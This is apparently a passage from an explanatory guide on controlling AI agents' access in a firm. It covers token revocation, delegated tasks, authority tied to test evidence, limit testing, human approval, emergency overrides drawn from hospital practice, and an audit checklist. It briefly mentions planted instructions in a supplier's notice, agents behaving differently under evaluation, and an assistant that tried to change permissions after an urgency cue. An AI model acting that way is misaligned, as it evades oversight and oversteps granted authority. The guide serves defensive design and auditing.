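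Checking every call from 500 agents would mean about 167 checks a second for the firm's server, and if the server failed, every agent would have to stop or carry on unchecked. Dana's firm could accept a saved decision for 30 seconds when the assistant reads ordinary orders and require a fresh check for every change. If the server went down, the assistant could keep reading for up to 30 seconds but couldn't change anything.

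To withdraw access immediately, the firm should first cancel the grant at the authorization server, so that the assistant can't get new tokens. It then has to cancel the existing tokens, including refresh tokens, and notify any system that accepts tokens without checking with the server. Finally, it should stop the assistant. MeriTalk reports that Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet says the employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch". If the switch only stops the program, anyone who has copied its tokens can still use them.

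### Queued jobs and delegated agents

Cancelling the assistant's credential affects its later requests, but work it has already started may continue. Zhou and Zhang argue that the effect of withdrawing access must depend on how far each operation has progressed.

| Work at the time of withdrawal | Effect of cancelling the credential | What else the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A change waiting in the firm's own queue | Perhaps none, if the queue runs jobs under its own identity | Recheck the grant just before the job runs |
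| A request already sent to another company | None | Ask that company to cancel it |
| A request that timed out | Blocks another attempt | Find out whether the first attempt went through |
| Data the assistant has copied | Blocks further reading | Delete the copies or restrict their use |
| A message someone has received | None | Tell the people affected, since nobody can recall it |
| A task passed to another agent | Depends on how the second agent got its token | Cancel every grant that came from the first |

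Outside services may be able to cancel a request, recognise a duplicate or report whether a request went through, but many can't do all three. Dana's firm should find out what each service can do before connecting the assistant to it. If a service can do none of these, the firm can't count on withdrawing a request after the assistant has sent it, so any check has to happen before the request is sent.

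Recognising duplicates is harder with agents than with ordinary software, which normally repeats the same request under the same number. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. If an order for four pumps times out, the assistant might place two orders for two pumps, and nothing in those orders would identify them to the supplier's system as a repeat.

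For delegated agents, the authorization server can record which grant each new grant came from, then cancel the first grant and all those derived from it together. Macaroons make this simple. If the issuer deletes the secret key behind the first token, it can no longer recompute the fingerprints needed to check the tokens agents derived from it, so it will reject them all.

Withdrawing access is harder when people share an agent. Suppose a document agent works for both Dana and a colleague. Shutting it down when Dana's authorization ends would needlessly interrupt the colleague's work. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, withdraws the link between two agents but leaves a shared agent available while someone else's authorization for it remains valid. The document agent should then drop Dana's task and continue with the colleague's, without using the colleague's authority to finish Dana's.

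### When the safety evidence lapses

Sometimes the firm should reduce an agent's authority even though nobody has changed jobs and the agent has done nothing wrong. Suppose the firm lets the assistant propose changes because it did well in tests. If the vendor then replaces the model behind the assistant, those test results may not apply to the new model.

Shajari, whose numbered versions of an agent's authority came up earlier, proposes a system that ties authority to evidence in this way. A piece of evidence counts only if it is both valid and applicable to current conditions:

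e counts at time t if valid(e, t) **and** applicable(e, conditions at t)

A valid test report can stop applying when conditions change. In Shajari's example, a firm has tested a trading agent under assumptions about how volatile the market is and how easily the agent can buy and sell. When the market is severely disrupted, those assumptions fail, even though the model, its tools and its credentials have not changed. The system might then lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval, or restrict the agent to making recommendations. New evidence can restore the agent's authority, but never above the ceiling that people have set.

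Somebody has to record which conditions each test depended on. If the firm never noted which model it tested, a model update won't trigger anything. Shajari acknowledges that his tests, in one simulated trading setting, don't show that the method prevents harmful behaviour in general. But a simple version needs little new technology. Dana's firm could make every permission to change something expire when the model, the prompt or a tool changes, and renew it after new tests.

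### Testing a limit

Suppose the firm runs the assistant on 50 practice tasks, and it never touches an order it shouldn't. This is weak evidence that the limits work. An assistant that broke a limit in 5% of its tasks would still have about an 8% chance of completing all 50 without breaking one. At 20 tasks a day, it would break a limit once a day on average. The assistant may also have had access to every order in the firm but not needed it. Zhou and Zhang therefore want tests to count the unauthorised effects that remain possible, as well as those an agent causes.

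The firm can count the possible violations by making a copy of the order system with invented data and sending it forbidden requests directly, using the assistant's token but not the model. Dana's team has 200 open orders, and the grant lets the assistant read one of them and propose a change to it. Trying both operations on every order makes 400 attempts, of which 2 should succeed and 398 should fail. If the token has lost its order number and contains only "may propose changes", another 199 attempts will succeed. The practice tasks would have revealed none of these 199 possible violations.

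The total doesn't measure how serious each failure is. One possible payment may matter more than 199 unwanted proposals that Dana would still have to confirm, so the report should list what could happen as well as how often. It should also include permitted requests that the system wrongly refused, because otherwise a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

The firm still has to test the whole assistant, because the assistant may find a route the testers didn't think of, such as a browser or a script. Testers can plant instructions in a supplier's notice, make a service time out, or withdraw the grant halfway through a task, and then record what the assistant does. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Tests that send requests directly with the token avoid this problem because they don't involve the model.

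The test copy needs the same rules as the live system, or the test will only show that the copy is safe. It must also have no network path to the live system, a separation that Anthropic's visa-form tests lacked.

### Human approval and emergency override

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions can prevent mistakes that the rules allow, while an emergency override lets someone do what the rules forbid. Both rely on a person's judgement where the rules fall short, and both stop being useful when people have to use them constantly.

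At the October 2026 conference in Washington, Phogat, the customs official, wanted a person always in the loop. Rojas, from the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies have the staff for that. According to MeriTalk, Rojas would have agents report back after they act and rely on continuous monitoring to catch problems.

Rojas is right if "in the loop" means approving every call. At 15 seconds per approval, an agent that makes 20 calls a minute would need five people reviewing without a break. But if only one call in 200 can do serious harm, the agent needs six approvals an hour, which take 90 seconds in total. Phogat's position is then practical, and reporting back isn't a good substitute, because a report that the agent has deleted an archive comes too late to prevent the deletion.

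ASD's ACSC and its partners take roughly this middle position in their joint guidance. They recommend human approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. For moderate risks they would accept approval by several agents, though agents that share a model may make the same mistakes.

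Systems that require approvals also need overrides, because the approver may be asleep when something urgent comes up. Hospitals have the most experience with this. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, and that in a crisis getting the information matters more than privacy. Many record systems therefore let staff "break the glass", or open a record without the usual authorization after giving a reason.

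Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on exceptions to its access controls. They found the exceptions "too frequent and widespread" to count as exceptions. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a Norwegian study of access control in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves, and about 45% of users had done so.

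Reviewing 50,000 emergency accesses at five minutes each would take one person more than two years of full-time work, so checking them all is impractical. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a simulation study, similarly concludes that a large hospital could not feasibly audit every such exception, and that auditing even a few percent would be a very large job. Many of the reasons in Rostad and Edsberg's log were also predefined or uninformative, and an employee snooping through records can pick "emergency" from a menu as easily as a doctor can.

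The staff probably weren't to blame for most of this. Malin, Nyemba and Paulett (2011), in *Learning Relational Policies from Electronic Health Record Access Logs*, note that hospital teams change constantly, which makes it hard to write suitable rules. When the rules block ordinary work, people use the override to do their jobs, and the few abuses are hard to spot among thousands of legitimate uses. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons gave them a starting point for working out what access staff needed without having to use exceptions. If nurses keep overriding the rules to read the records of patients who have just moved to their ward, the hospital should write a rule for transfers.

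Two later designs try to limit overrides. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) restricts emergency access to the smallest set of records relevant to the emergency. In the code for *A Patient-Centric Blockchain Framework for Secure Electronic Health Record Management* (2025), an emergency grant includes two physicians, an expiry time and a reason, and stays marked unconfirmed until one of the physicians confirms it. The physician who requested access can confirm it, so the confirmation isn't an independent review.

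Suppose a customer needs the missing pumps tonight, and Dana's firm can't reach its second approver. An override could let Dana's manager release that one order within two hours, giving a reason in her own words, and somebody else would review it the next day. The assistant must not be able to start an override itself, because an attacker can easily write that something is urgent. In Vuppala's test, a remark about an absent owner and a deadline was enough to make an assistant try to change permissions. The firm should count its overrides each month and re-examine the rule if the number rises.

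### A checklist for an auditor

An auditor should test access controls wherever possible, using a test account or a copy of the system, because a written policy doesn't show what the software will do.

| What to check | How to check it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Compare the registry with running agents and working keys | An agent or key that isn't in the registry |
| Records | Pick 20 changes at random and trace each to a person, agent, grant and action | A change that leads only to an employee's login |
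| Protection of logs | Try to delete an entry with an agent's credential | The entry disappears |
| Unused permissions | Compare each agent's permissions with its logs since the last review | An unused permission that nobody has justified in writing |
| Withdrawal | Remove a test user's role while her agent makes 20 calls a minute, and count the later calls | More calls than the firm's stated maximum |
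| Queues and delegates | Withdraw a grant with one job queued and one task passed on | Either one finishes |
| Forbidden operations | Read the latest test results and repeat a few of the attempts | A forbidden request succeeds, or the test counted only what the agent chose to do |
| Lapsed evidence | Find the last change of model, prompt or tools | The agent kept its authority, and nobody checked whether the old tests still applied |
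| Human approval | Look at how long each approval took and how many requests people refused | Approvals faster than anyone could read the request |
| Emergency override | Count the uses, and read the reasons and reviews | People reviewed their own overrides, or use kept rising and nobody looked at the rule |
| Stopping an agent | Ask the employee responsible for it to stop it now | She doesn't know how, or its tokens still work afterwards |
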